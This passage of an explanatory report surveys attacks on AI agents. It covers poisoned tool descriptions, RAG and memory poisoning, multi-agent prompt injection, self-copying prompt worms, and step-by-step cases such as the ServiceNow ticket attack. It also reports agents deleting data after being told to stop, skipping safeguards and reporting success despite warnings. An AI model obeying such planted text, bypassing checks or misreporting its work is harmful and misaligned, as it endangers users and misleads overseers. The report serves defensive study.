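| A parameter that asks for information the tool does not need | 76.50% | 98.75% |
| A result that pretends to be a message from the user | 45.69% | 0.33% |
| A result that pretends to be an error message | 39.21% | 1.31% |
| Instructions in a tool's description | 20.21% | 48.85% |
| Instructions in a file that a harmless tool reads | 20.00% | 30.00% |

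The result in the first row is less serious than it looks because, in the published example, the extra parameter is for the name of the language model, which few companies would mind revealing. Leaving out the three attack types that use this trick lowers GPT-5's overall rate from 37.17% to about 21%. The result still matters because a supplier could ask for a customer's date of birth in the same way, and most models would probably fill in the field.

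GPT-5 almost never followed instructions in a hostile tool's results, but it followed those in the tool's description about half the time. This may be because OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt, which contained the descriptions, the highest priority and tool results the lowest. The 30% rate for instructions in files fits that explanation less well.

MCP-SafetyBench is smaller, with 245 cases in five fields such as financial analysis and web search. Zong and colleagues paired each task with one of 20 types of attack and tested 13 models. Overall attack success rates ranged from 29.80% against Qwen3-235B to 48.16% against o4-mini. Poisoned tool descriptions that redirected the agent to a different tool worked in 70.63% of attempts, while other kinds averaged 19.05%.

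The highest figure, 100% for forged identity data, is weak evidence about the models because the attacker in those cases had already altered the agent's own software. The model received false information about who was making the request and could not check it. Someone with that much access could probably do harm without using the model.

Both teams conclude that better performance tends to come with weaker security. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model that is good at using tools and following instructions is also good at carrying out an attacker's task. Zong and colleagues found a moderate correlation between how often models completed tasks under attack and how often the attacks succeeded. But a model's performance without any attack was almost unrelated to its resistance (r = 0.13), so a company does not have to choose a weak model to get a safe one. GPT-5 is also an exception, since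 it completed 84.33% of its tasks in Zhang's tests with a below-average attack success rate.

Each team also tried one defence. Zhang and colleagues added a classifier for risky tool calls. It lowered the average attack rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 56.50% to 48.91%. Zong and colleagues put a safety warning before the user's request, which changed the overall rate by just over one percentage point. The warning helped against openly dangerous requests, such as requests to steal credentials, but attacks with imitated tool names became more successful, perhaps because a copied name does not look dangerous.

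All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the rates a company would see with a current model. The differences between methods are more likely to hold for newer models, especially where the model lacks the information to tell a genuine tool from a copy.

Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on the 53 financial tasks with different numbers of servers. Going from two servers to four raised the share of completed tasks from 24.53% to 30.19%, and the attack success rate from 43.40% to 47.17%. The increase in attacks was from 23 successes to 25, a difference that chance could easily produce. Each task included only one attack, so the test could not measure how many new routes for data the extra servers had opened.

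## Poisoned memory and knowledge bases

Text from a hostile tool normally leaves an agent's context when the conversation ends. If the software saves that text, the attack can recur in a later conversation, possibly with another customer. Attackers can also plant text in the documents that an agent searches. Researchers call both methods poisoning.

### How stored text returns to the context

The shop's agent cannot read every policy page and old support ticket before it answers, so the retrieval step selects a few. It usually relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software prepares vectors for all the shop's documents in advance, and when a customer asks a question, it turns the question into a vector as well. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the score of a stored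 text T for a question Q as:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Here f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for questions and texts (often the same model), and Sim measures how closely two vectors match. The software adds the highest-scoring texts to the context, five of them in most of Zou's tests. A high score means a text is about the same subject as the question, but it doesn't show whether the text is true or who wrote it.

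Many memory systems use the same kind of search, but the agent's software writes the entries itself. After each session (one conversation or task), it saves a record, and before the next session it looks for records that match the new request. Some systems keep notes on whole sessions, while others have a model extract facts, such as a customer's preferred delivery day. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five such systems. One of them, Letta, also has a core memory that supplies the same saved text across sessions.

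### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a planted text must meet for the attack to work. The search must return the text for the question the attacker targets, and the text must then make the model give the answer the attacker wants. With an agent, the attacker's goal can also be an action, such as issuing a refund.

The attack builds each text from two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to steer the model's answer. If the attacker knows nothing about the embedding model, the first part is the target question, because no text is closer in meaning to a question than the question itself. The second part is a short false passage, written by a language model, that supports the wrong answer. Neither retrieval nor steering was enough alone. On one set of questions, texts that only repeated the question were retrieved every time but produced the attacker's answer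 in 3% of cases. Texts tuned only to steer the model's answer were never retrieved, and the attack succeeded in 2% of cases.

The overall success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(effect, once retrieved)

Yang and colleagues planted an instruction in a tool result that an agent read once, then gave the agent further tasks. When the agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and a memory system called Graphiti, the search returned the planted material in 33.43% of later tasks, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 23.21% of those. The attack therefore succeeded in 7.76% of later tasks overall (0.3343 × 0.2321), and a defence that halved either rate would halve that figure.

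### Early attacks

The first three attacks here are mainly of historical interest because they were tested on old models or published before current models existed.

PoisonedRAG tests an attack in which the attacker can add texts to a knowledge base but cannot read it or query the model. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among about 2.7 million genuine ones. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of 100 target questions. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and three sets of questions, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. But the search returned only five texts per question, the same number that had been planted, so the model usually read only false ones. An agent that also saw the shop's real policy might be harder to mislead. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs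 only one planted text per question.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker with more access, who could write to the agent's memory and inspect its embedding model. The attack also required the user's request to contain a trigger, a short phrase that made the search return the planted entries. The researchers planted 20 entries among 23,000 in a driving agent, 4 among 10,000 in a question-answering agent and 2 among about 700 in a healthcare agent. The agents used GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.

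The paper's abstract gives an average success rate above 80%, but that figure matches the retrieval rate of 81.2%. The attack achieved its final aim in 62.6% of tests. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, so a company that tested the agent with ordinary questions would probably not have noticed the attack. The need for a trigger gives an employee's assistant some protection, because the attacker has to get the phrase into the employee's request, but it does not protect a customer-facing agent, where the attacker can type the phrase directly.

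An attacker can also write to memory just by talking to the agent. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker asks a question about one subject and adds reasoning that leads towards another. The agent writes out the connecting steps and saves the exchange as an example for later use. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the added reasoning each time, so that the saved exchanges look more ordinary.

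If the shop's support agent keeps one memory for all customers, an attacker doesn't need a victim's login for this kind of attack, because anyone can open a chat. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, call such attacks impractical because the attacker would need that login to talk to the agent, which is a fair objection for a personal assistant.

### Results on current models

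Torres and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only send the victim an email or a calendar invitation. In their main example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. They tested 16 such scenarios with five memory systems and four models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One message per scenario was enough. The assistants stored the false information in about 98% of tests. Their behaviour changed in about 60%, which Torres and colleagues describe as the rate after retrieval, so the overall rate may be somewhat lower.

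Yang and colleagues measured how much one planted instruction affected later tasks. The table shows their results for GPT-5.6 Luna. Every column except the third gives a share of all later tasks. For the last column, a second model repeatedly rewrote the planted text to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Planted material retrieved | Goal carried out, once retrieved | Overall | Overall with tuned text |
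|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.84% | 23.39% | 21.02% | 44.01% |
| Memora | 86.18% | 23.65% | 20.38% | 29.76% |
| Letta | 64.88% | 23.59% | 15.30% | 46.26% |
| Mem0 | 56.70% | 13.93% | 7.90% | 21.02% |
| Graphiti | 33.43% | 23.21% | 7.76% | 9.31% |

Before tuning, the systems differed mainly in how often they returned the planted material. In one Graphiti run, the database held the hostile text word for word, but the search returned short facts that left it out. Tuning helped the attacker most with Letta, mainly because the agent became much more likely to act on what it retrieved.

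These rates are lower than the 60% that Torres and colleagues found, probably because Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many that had little to do with the attack. Torres and colleagues tested each false memory with the kind of request it was written for.

Genuine records already in memory also offer some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, the highest overall rate was 5.32%, and the attack on Letta never worked. A newly installed agent with an empty memory may therefore be at greater risk than one that has served customers for a year.

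### Memory planted through "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies have already tried to poison the memory of assistants in everyday use. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, designed to plant a lasting recommendation. All 31 were real businesses, including a security vendor. Many of the prompts were behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons was marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

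Microsoft demonstrated the effect with a fictional website and a popular, unnamed assistant. After one click, the assistant's saved memories, which carry over to later conversations, listed the site as a trusted source. The demonstration shows that the entry was saved, but not that it changed a later recommendation. Microsoft also counted attempts rather than successes, and says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

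Microsoft says it defends its Copilot assistant with filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and continuous monitoring. It also says several behaviours reported earlier no longer work. Users can view and delete saved memories or turn off the memory feature.

Separating the user's instructions from outside content is probably the least effective of these measures against the buttons, because the hostile text arrives as the user's own message. Deleting entries works only if the user recognises them as malicious, and a note that calls a real business reliable does not look like an attack. Microsoft therefore also advises security teams to search email and Teams messages for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" in the prompt.

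### Why persistence changes the response to an incident

Like the leads planted in Salesforce, a poisoned entry stays in storage after the company fixes the flaw that let it in. Deleting the original email does not remove the entry either.

The entry may also be hard to find, because memory systems often rewrite what they save and a search for the attacker's exact words can miss it. Yang and colleagues used a language model to recognise rewritten and partial copies. They also found that planted material spread within memory. An agent that acts on a poisoned entry may save a record of what it did, and that record can lead it to repeat the action. With the tuned text in Letta, 53% of later tasks that retrieved planted material retrieved both an original entry and a later copy, so deleting only the original would have left the copy in place.

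The attack's effect may not wear off over time either. In runs of up to 60 sessions, it weakened as sessions passed in four of the five systems, but in Letta it stayed at around 15% even after more than 30 sessions.

If many users share a memory, one entry can affect all of them. Natanzi and Tang list this cross-user contamination as a separate risk. Suppose a false refund rule got into a memory that a shop's agent uses in 1,000 chats a day. At the Graphiti rate of 7.76%, it would affect about 78 chats a day until someone noticed. To restore the system, the shop would need to know which chats had used the entry, so its software has to record what the agent retrieves in each chat.

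### Labels, separate stores, expiry and review

**Provenance labels** record where an entry came from. They are useful only if a later step acts on them and the system keeps them when it summarises or merges entries. They can also be wrong. For example, a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button would carry the user's label, which is the most trusted one.

Giving each customer a **separate memory** limits who can be harmed, because an attacker who lies to the agent can poison only his own. But the agent then can't use what it learns from one customer to help another unless an employee transfers the lesson. Separating memory by type of work would probably achieve less. Yang and colleagues found that material planted for one kind of task, such as banking, was most effective on that kind, though it also affected other kinds in four of the five systems.

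**Expiry** deletes entries after a set time. Natanzi and Tang recommend freshness checks, a related idea, but do not measure their effect. The persistence in Letta is a reason to set a time limit, but an attacker may need only a few days. Copies must also keep the original's date, or each use of the poisoned entry will extend its life. The shop would also lose some genuine preferences.

**Reviewing writes** to memory and knowledge bases is the defense with the best evidence. Filters for prompt injection are not enough, because a false fact may not contain an instruction. When Torres and colleagues asked a GPT model to look for injections, it caught 85% of payloads worded as orders but only 6% of those worded as polite requests or plain facts.

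They then built a defence that assesses each entry before the agent saves it. Its middle setting has a model score the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness from 0 to 1, and calculates a vulnerability score:

V = type × (1 − origin)

It rejects an entry if V is 0.6 or more. This formula has a serious gap because contact details have a type score of only 0.1. A false address from an untrusted sender (origin 0.2) therefore gets V = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, far below the threshold. A separate usefulness test can still reject the entry, but it accepts one that looks essential even if the trust score is zero. The gap may partly explain why this setting still let through at least 70% of the attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

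In the strictest setting, one model applies a seven-point checklist to an entry, and a second looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. This reduced the share of attacks stored to 15% on average with three of the four models. The small Llama 3.1 8B could not apply the checklist reliably and let through 77%. Torres and colleagues also added a screen that checks entries again when the agent retrieves them. With both measures, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on average with the three stronger models, and 20% with Llama. Answer quality fell only slightly, by at most about 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, in the memory system they examined most closely. They did not test adaptive attacks.

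The shop can avoid part of the problem by keeping its most sensitive facts out of the agent's memory. If the agent always takes refund rules from a document that only staff can edit, and email addresses from the customer's account, a false memory entry about either does not affect what the agent's tools do.

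## Attacks and failures that spread between agents

A poisoned memory entry affects only the agents that use that memory. If the shop divides its work among several agents, hostile text can also spread through the messages they send each other and reach an agent that never reads anything from outside.

### How companies arrange agents

Suppose the shop replaces its support agent with specialists. One reads incoming mail, one looks up orders, one pays refunds and one writes to customers. The shop could connect them in several ways:

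- A coordinator, or orchestrator, splits each request into tasks, delegates them to the specialists and decides from their reports what happens next.
- In a chain, each agent works on the previous agent's output. The mail reader summarises the complaint, the order agent adds the purchase, and the refund agent decides.
- Peers share a workspace, such as a folder or message board, and each reads what the others have written.

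Agents mostly exchange text, either information or a delegated task. They may also exchange files and credentials. If a coordinator gives its own access token to a specialist, the specialist can do everything that token allows, even if its job is only to look up orders.

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages. A coordinator uses metadata to choose which agent acts next, so a false error report can change what the whole system does.

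### Why an agent trusts a colleague

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, gave 18 models a command that would install malware and a tool that could run it. Seventeen models ran the command when it was in the user's prompt, and 15 ran the same command when it was in a retrieved document. All 18 ran it when another agent passed it on, including models that had refused it from the other sources. These figures don't show how often each model failed, and the models date from July 2025 or earlier.

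An agent in a multi-agent system is supposed to carry out tasks that other agents delegate to it. If the software presents a delegated task as a user message, the model gives the task the same priority as a request from a user. Lupinacci and colleagues suggest that safety mechanisms designed for conversations with people work less well when the request comes from another agent.

Information about who wrote a request may also be lost as agents pass it on. If the mail reader, acting as a confused deputy, turns a stranger's email into a task for the refund agent, the refund agent receives what looks like another agent's request, with no sign that a stranger wrote it.

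### How Now Assist agents recruited each other

Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also found BodySnatcher, demonstrated the problem in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agent product. The Hacker News (2025) reported his findings in November.

Now Assist agents can find and enlist each other for tasks they cannot complete alone. According to AppOmni, the default settings allowed this without any decision by the customer. Both available language models supported discovery, agents in the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and every newly published agent was discoverable.

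Costello used two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. One categorises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. Only an administrator could use them. The attack worked like this:

1. A user with few rights created a ticket. Its description told any agent reading it to copy in the text of a confidential ticket, and to find other agents if it could not do this itself.
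2. The administrator asked the categorising agent to process the new ticket.
3. ServiceNow's software found the more powerful agent and gave it the part of the work that the categorising agent could not do.
4. That agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where he could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout but did not stop the attack. The access rules did not stop it either, because the agents acted with the rights of the person who had started the conversation, in this case the administrator. Giving an agent its user's rights protects other people from a dishonest user, but it does not protect an honest user from malicious instructions in a ticket. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a malicious user an administrator and to send records out by email.

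ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Customers can change all these settings, but many would not have known that their agents were in a team. In the same month, AppOmni (2025) launched a product for monitoring these agents, but Costello's main recommendations do not require it. He advises companies to put agents with different tasks in separate teams and to require a person's approval before a tool changes records or sends email. Separate teams would limit the tools the injection could reach, though they would not stop the injection itself.

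### A false error message that redirects the coordinator

Triedman and colleagues attacked the coordinator's decisions. In their simplest example, a user asks to see a file. The specialist that opens it finds a fake error message saying that the file has to be run as a program before anyone can read it. The specialist reports this to the coordinator, which tells another agent to run the file. Running it gives the attacker control of the computer.

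The researchers tested three open-source systems for building groups of agents, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with up to four models from OpenAI and Google. In the main test, a web page led the agents to download the hostile file. The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64%, but AutoGen's averages appear to have been swapped with those from a test using local files. The results for individual models imply that the web attack on AutoGen succeeded in 67% to 77% of attempts.

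GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but the web attack succeeded in 58% to 90% of attempts with that model, depending on the system. A model's refusals in a chat therefore don't reliably predict what a group of agents will do.

Three older injection templates almost never worked in the same systems, and Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack differs from indirect injection. That conclusion is debatable, because the attack also relies on agents following outside text as an instruction, and the comparison shows only that three particular wordings failed. Fu and colleagues likewise found that error messages were the most effective disguise against single coding agents.

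The more lasting finding may be that agents failed to pass on or heed warnings. In several Crew AI tests, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote a warning next to it, but reported success to the coordinator, which then ordered the coding agent to run the code. In an AutoGen test, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file reader wrote some instead. It added a comment that nobody should run the code, but a third agent ran it. One agent's refusal protects the company only if the software stops the task or the other agents respect the refusal.

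### Prompts that copy themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a text version called Morris II, after a 1988 internet worm. It arrives as an email to someone whose AI assistant stores incoming messages and retrieves them when drafting new ones. Once retrieved, the text makes the model copy the whole prompt into the new draft, along with private details from other emails. The next recipient's assistant stores that email, and the cycle repeats. The private details go to the email's recipients rather than the attacker, so this version is more useful for embarrassing victims than for making money.

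The researchers built their own assistant and ran it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, a former energy company. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails for each draft, about 20% of its replies contained a copy of the worm's prompt and private data. In a separate test where the worm was always in the context, the prompt still copied itself in more than 90% of attempts up to the eleventh step of a chain, and in 40% to 80% by the twentieth.

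*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible and notes that nobody observed it on public email systems. The Morris II experiment also left out the employee who would normally read a draft before sending it. The worm added visible sections to each email, including a numbered list of private information. Most people would probably delete these sections, but an agent that answers mail overnight has nobody to check its drafts.

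A self-copying prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output, so defenders can look for it by comparing the two. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that does this, and it caught every worm in their tests while wrongly flagging 1.5% of harmless cases.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied how a hostile prompt spreads through a chain of agents in one company's system, where only the first agent reads outside material. The prompt contained tasks for different roles, so an agent with database access would add customer records to it and an agent that could write code would send them out. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, a prompt that did not copy itself struggled to get past two agents. A self-copying prompt got further, though its success rate was about 20% lower than when all the agents shared the full history.

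Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns where agents talked in random pairs. Starting from one infected agent, the prompt reached all 10 agents in about 5 turns, and all 50 in a larger town in about 11. The agents' software used a model to rate the importance of each memory, and the prompt included an instruction to give it the highest score. Without this instruction, the infection died out after three turns.

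Lee and Tiwari's defence put the sending agent's name in front of each message. Used alone, this lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. On its own, marking agents' text with a special symbol still let 76% of attacks through after the researchers adapted their attack prompt. The two measures together stopped every attack, although the researchers warn that automatically generated prompts might still get past them.

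These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer ones in a harder setting, where each assistant belonged to a different person and had a private memory. The assistants never exchanged messages, but their users passed documents to each other. A poisoned report could enter one assistant's memory, and the assistant could then put the attack into the next document it wrote. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight handovers.

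In the main version of the attack, each infected assistant sent its new documents to the attacker's web service, which restored a complete copy of the prompt. When assistants had to reproduce the prompt without this service, they shortened or reworded it, and the attack weakened at each step. Blocking connections to unapproved sites would therefore stop the more effective version.

### Fourteen attack routes and four defences

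In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) compared 14 attack routes in a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. They wrote 50 hostile inputs for each route and tried them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. An attack counted as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. The middle column of the table shows results when the agents' only protection was rules in their system prompts.

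| Where the attack enters | Inputs | Success with prompt rules only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 150 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 200 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 200 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The coordinator's decisions | 150 | 28% | 3.4% |

Attacks through tools succeeded most often. An attack would also usually start with a tool, because an attacker must compromise one agent before using it to send hostile messages to others. If the two steps were independent, an attack that entered through a tool and then targeted a second agent would succeed about 13% of the time (0.43 × 0.31).

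The 43% and 31% figures are probably high even for these older models, because Paul and Nandy report the highest of the three models' results for each route. With 200 inputs, chance could also move either figure by six or seven percentage points.

According to the paper, the four defences lowered the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the category results in the last column average 3.2% when weighted by the number of inputs. The 1.2% figure is also odd, because 1.2% of 200 inputs would be 2.4 successes, which is not a whole number. The results therefore support a large reduction, but its exact size is uncertain.

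The defences work in different ways:

- Signed messages carry a cryptographic signature and a record of where their content came from. This alone lowered the success of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%, which is surprisingly good. A signature proves which agent sent a message, but a hijacked agent can put a valid signature on a hostile one. The result may depend on the record of origins or on how the test inserted its messages.
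- Checks on every message entering or leaving an agent lowered the success of attacks through tools from 43% to 9.5%. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless material. If that rate applies to each message independently, about 29% of harmless tasks with 15 messages would trigger at least one false alarm.
- Separate tool permissions for each agent did not reduce attacks through messages at all, but they stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role.
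- A monitor for unusual communication lowered the success of attacks on the coordinator from 28% to 4.5%.

The 4.2% figure does not estimate the risk from an attacker who knows how the system works, because the researchers tested the four defences with a fixed set of inputs. They had rewritten failed inputs only when testing the weaker protection, the rules in the system prompts. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an adaptive attacker might do better, and cite a review in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

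### When an infection grows

A simple model from the study of epidemics shows when a self-copying prompt would spread. Suppose each infected agent sends one message to each of n clean agents, and each message infects its recipient with probability p. The expected number of new infections is:

R = n × p

With five recipients and the 31% from Paul and Nandy's test, each infected agent infects an average of R = 5 × 0.31 = 1.55 others, so the infection grows. Starting from one agent, the expected number of new infections is 1.55 in the first round, 2.4 in the second and 3.7 in the third. With three recipients, R falls to 0.93 and the infection eventually dies out. The company can therefore stop the spread by blocking more messages or by limiting each agent to fewer recipients.

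The 31% is probably too high for this purpose because it includes any agent that acted outside its role, even if it didn't pass the prompt on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) measures something closer to p. An infected agent talks to a fixed number of clean ones, and a model then judges from the conversations and changed files whether each clean agent became infected.

Agents also differ in how many others they can infect. In a system with a coordinator, the specialists may be able to contact only the coordinator, so an infected specialist exposes one agent, while an infected coordinator exposes all the specialists. An average across agents hides this difference. The infection also runs out of clean agents, which is why growth slowed over time in Lee and Tiwari's towns. In a company with six agents, it might never reach a third round of growth.

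Real agents may also exchange many messages. If each message had an independent 31% chance of infecting the recipient, at least one of ten messages to the same agent would succeed about 98% of the time. But attempts are rarely independent. If all the agents use the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on most of them, and wording that fails on one may fail on all. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that in a later version of the email experiment, each infected assistant infected 20 others within one to three days.

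Finally, R is an average, and chance matters a lot at the start of an outbreak. Even if every assumption held, an infection with five recipients and a 31% success rate would die out on its own about 29% of the time, usually because the first agent infected no others. A single test in which nothing spread is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Errors that spread without an attacker

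Agents can also influence each other in harmful ways when nobody is attacking them. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that large numbers of agents had coordinated without authorisation during testing. A more ordinary problem is that one agent makes a false statement and another relies on it.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that her broken lamp "might be from a bad batch". The mail reader summarises this as "lamp from a faulty batch". The order agent finds 200 other customers who bought the same lamp and lists them as affected, and the refund agent pays them all. Each agent acted sensibly on what it received, but the first summary dropped the customer's "might". A lone agent can make the same mistake, but it would still have her email in its context when deciding on the refund.

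Small error rates add up along a chain of agents. If each of five agents introduced a false statement in 2% of tasks and none corrected another's mistakes, about 10% of tasks would end with at least one false statement. Later agents can also correct errors, so a longer chain is not always worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies both effects by inserting false statements into chains of agents and tracking what happens to them. It notes that a score for the final answer cannot show which agent introduced an error, or whether later agents made it better or worse.

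Adding another agent to check the work helps less if that agent reads the same summary. It may approve the refund because a refund follows logically from a faulty batch. Syed and colleagues list agreement on an incorrect view as a typical problem when agents work as peers. Several agents repeating one unsupported claim can look like independent confirmation.

The shop could give the checking agent the customer's original email and the order record instead of the summary. It could also limit the mail reader's messages to an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list, as it did with the courier's claims tool. The mail reader could still choose the wrong complaint type, but it could not turn a complaint about one broken lamp into 200 refunds.

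## Unpredictable actions with no attacker involved

The 200 mistaken lamp refunds involved several agents that relied on a distorted summary. A single agent can do similar damage, even if every email is legitimate and every tool works as documented. It may respond to the same request in different ways, lose an instruction halfway through a long task, or find an unsafe way around an obstacle. In 2025 and 2026, agents that nobody had attacked deleted two live databases, as well as 48,218 files from a developer's computer.

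### Why the same request can end differently

Some of the variation comes from the way models write text. For each new token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software converts the scores to probabilities and usually picks a token at random according to them. If zᵢ is the score of token i, its probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the shop's agent can continue with either "refund" or "photo" (to ask for a picture of the broken lamp), and "refund" scores 2 points higher. At T = 1, the software picks "refund" 88% of the time and "photo" 12%. At T = 0.5, the split is 98% to 2%. A low temperature makes the agent pick the higher-scoring action more consistently, even when that action is wrong. Even at a temperature of zero, small rounding differences on the servers can change the output.

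A one-token difference has greater consequences in an agent than in a chatbot because it can change which action the agent takes. If the agent asks the customer for a photo, the customer's answer enters the context and affects every later step. If it pays the refund instead, the company has already sent the money.

Customers describe the same problem in different words. "My lamp came broken" may lead the agent to the rules on damage in transit, and "my lamp doesn't work" to the rules on defects. A shop can test some phrasings but not all.

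Instructions often leave out limits that a colleague would take for granted. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". In *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), Archit Lohokare, head of the security company AppViewX, describes an agent that was told to "create a sample database for testing purposes". It found a login key, copied real customer data from a remote server and put it where the whole team could see it. Lohokare does not name the company, so readers cannot check the story, but the agent's actions fit the literal instruction.

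An agent can also lose a restriction it was given. In late February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her Gmail account. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the agent had worked as intended on a small test inbox. In her real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, even though she told it to stop. Yue explained on X that she had instructed the agent to ask before acting. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the conversation, and the shortened version left out her instruction. Her test could not have revealed this problem because the small inbox fit in the agent's context window.

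Finally, an agent may act on a false assumption about its environment, for example that a folder holds only copies. It may have no reason to check the assumption until after it has acted.

### Reliability over repeated attempts

A successful demonstration shows that an agent can do a task once, but a shop needs it to succeed every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p:

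pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds at a task 95% of the time has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of succeeding eight times in a row. If eight customers report the same problem, there is about a one-in-three chance that the agent mishandles at least one case.

A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is useful when a programmer can run an agent several times and keep the version that works, but a shop cannot do this with refunds because every attempt pays out money.

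To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate is:

pass^k ≈ C(c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts, and C(c,k) is the number of those choices that contain only successes. With 8 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for k = 2 is 28/45, or about 62%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its tasks.

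Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2024 with τ-bench (tau-bench), a test for customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has tools and a policy document to follow. The test compares the company's database at the end with the correct final state. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25% on all eight of eight attempts.

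If all the tasks had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have given a pass^8 of only about 2%. The measured result was much higher because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and usually failed others. A company can therefore use repeated tests to find the requests its agent handles unreliably and assign those to employees.

Newer models do much better. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91.9% of retail tasks and 99.3% of telecom tasks on single attempts in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. If all tasks were equally hard, these figures would give a pass^8 of about 51% in retail and 95% in telecom. The real values are probably higher because failures cluster on difficult tasks, as they did in 2024. Later models may have improved on these scores.

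The measure does not account for how much harm a failure does. An agent that gives up and calls an employee fails the task, and so does one that refunds the wrong customer. A shop might reasonably prefer an agent that fails more often if it fails by calling an employee.

### Detours after a blocked step

When a step fails in ordinary software, the program stops or runs code written for that failure. An agent can instead make a new plan, which is useful if a courier's website is down but dangerous if the failed step was a safety check. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, tested how often agents carry on without the check.

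They present this as a possible attack. For example, if two programs share a limited allowance of requests to a scanning service, someone who controls one program can use up the allowance and block the other's scans. The agent never reads hostile text in such an attack, and an ordinary outage can produce the same error message, so the results are also relevant when nobody is attacking.

The study used 12 tasks, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Every task had a safeguard that the agent had to complete first:

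- keeping a copy of the original before changing a file
- scanning a file and confirming permission before uploading it
- checking access rights before running a database query.

Ma and colleagues ran seven models on these tasks, for a total of 756 runs. Each run had no faults, random faults, or faults in the safeguard itself. Afterwards, they checked the files, uploads and queries instead of relying on the agents' reports.

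| Condition | Agent acted without the safeguard | Agent dropped the safeguard after a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No faults | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Faults in the safeguard | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Even when everything worked, agents skipped the safeguard in a third of the runs. A company that saw such an agent misbehave during an outage might blame the outage for something the agent often does without one. The gap between the two kinds of fault exists partly because agents ran into the random faults less often.

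The agents still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs where they dropped a safeguard after a fault. A manager who checked only whether the report had been uploaded would have seen nothing wrong. A benchmark that scores only the result would miss the problem too.

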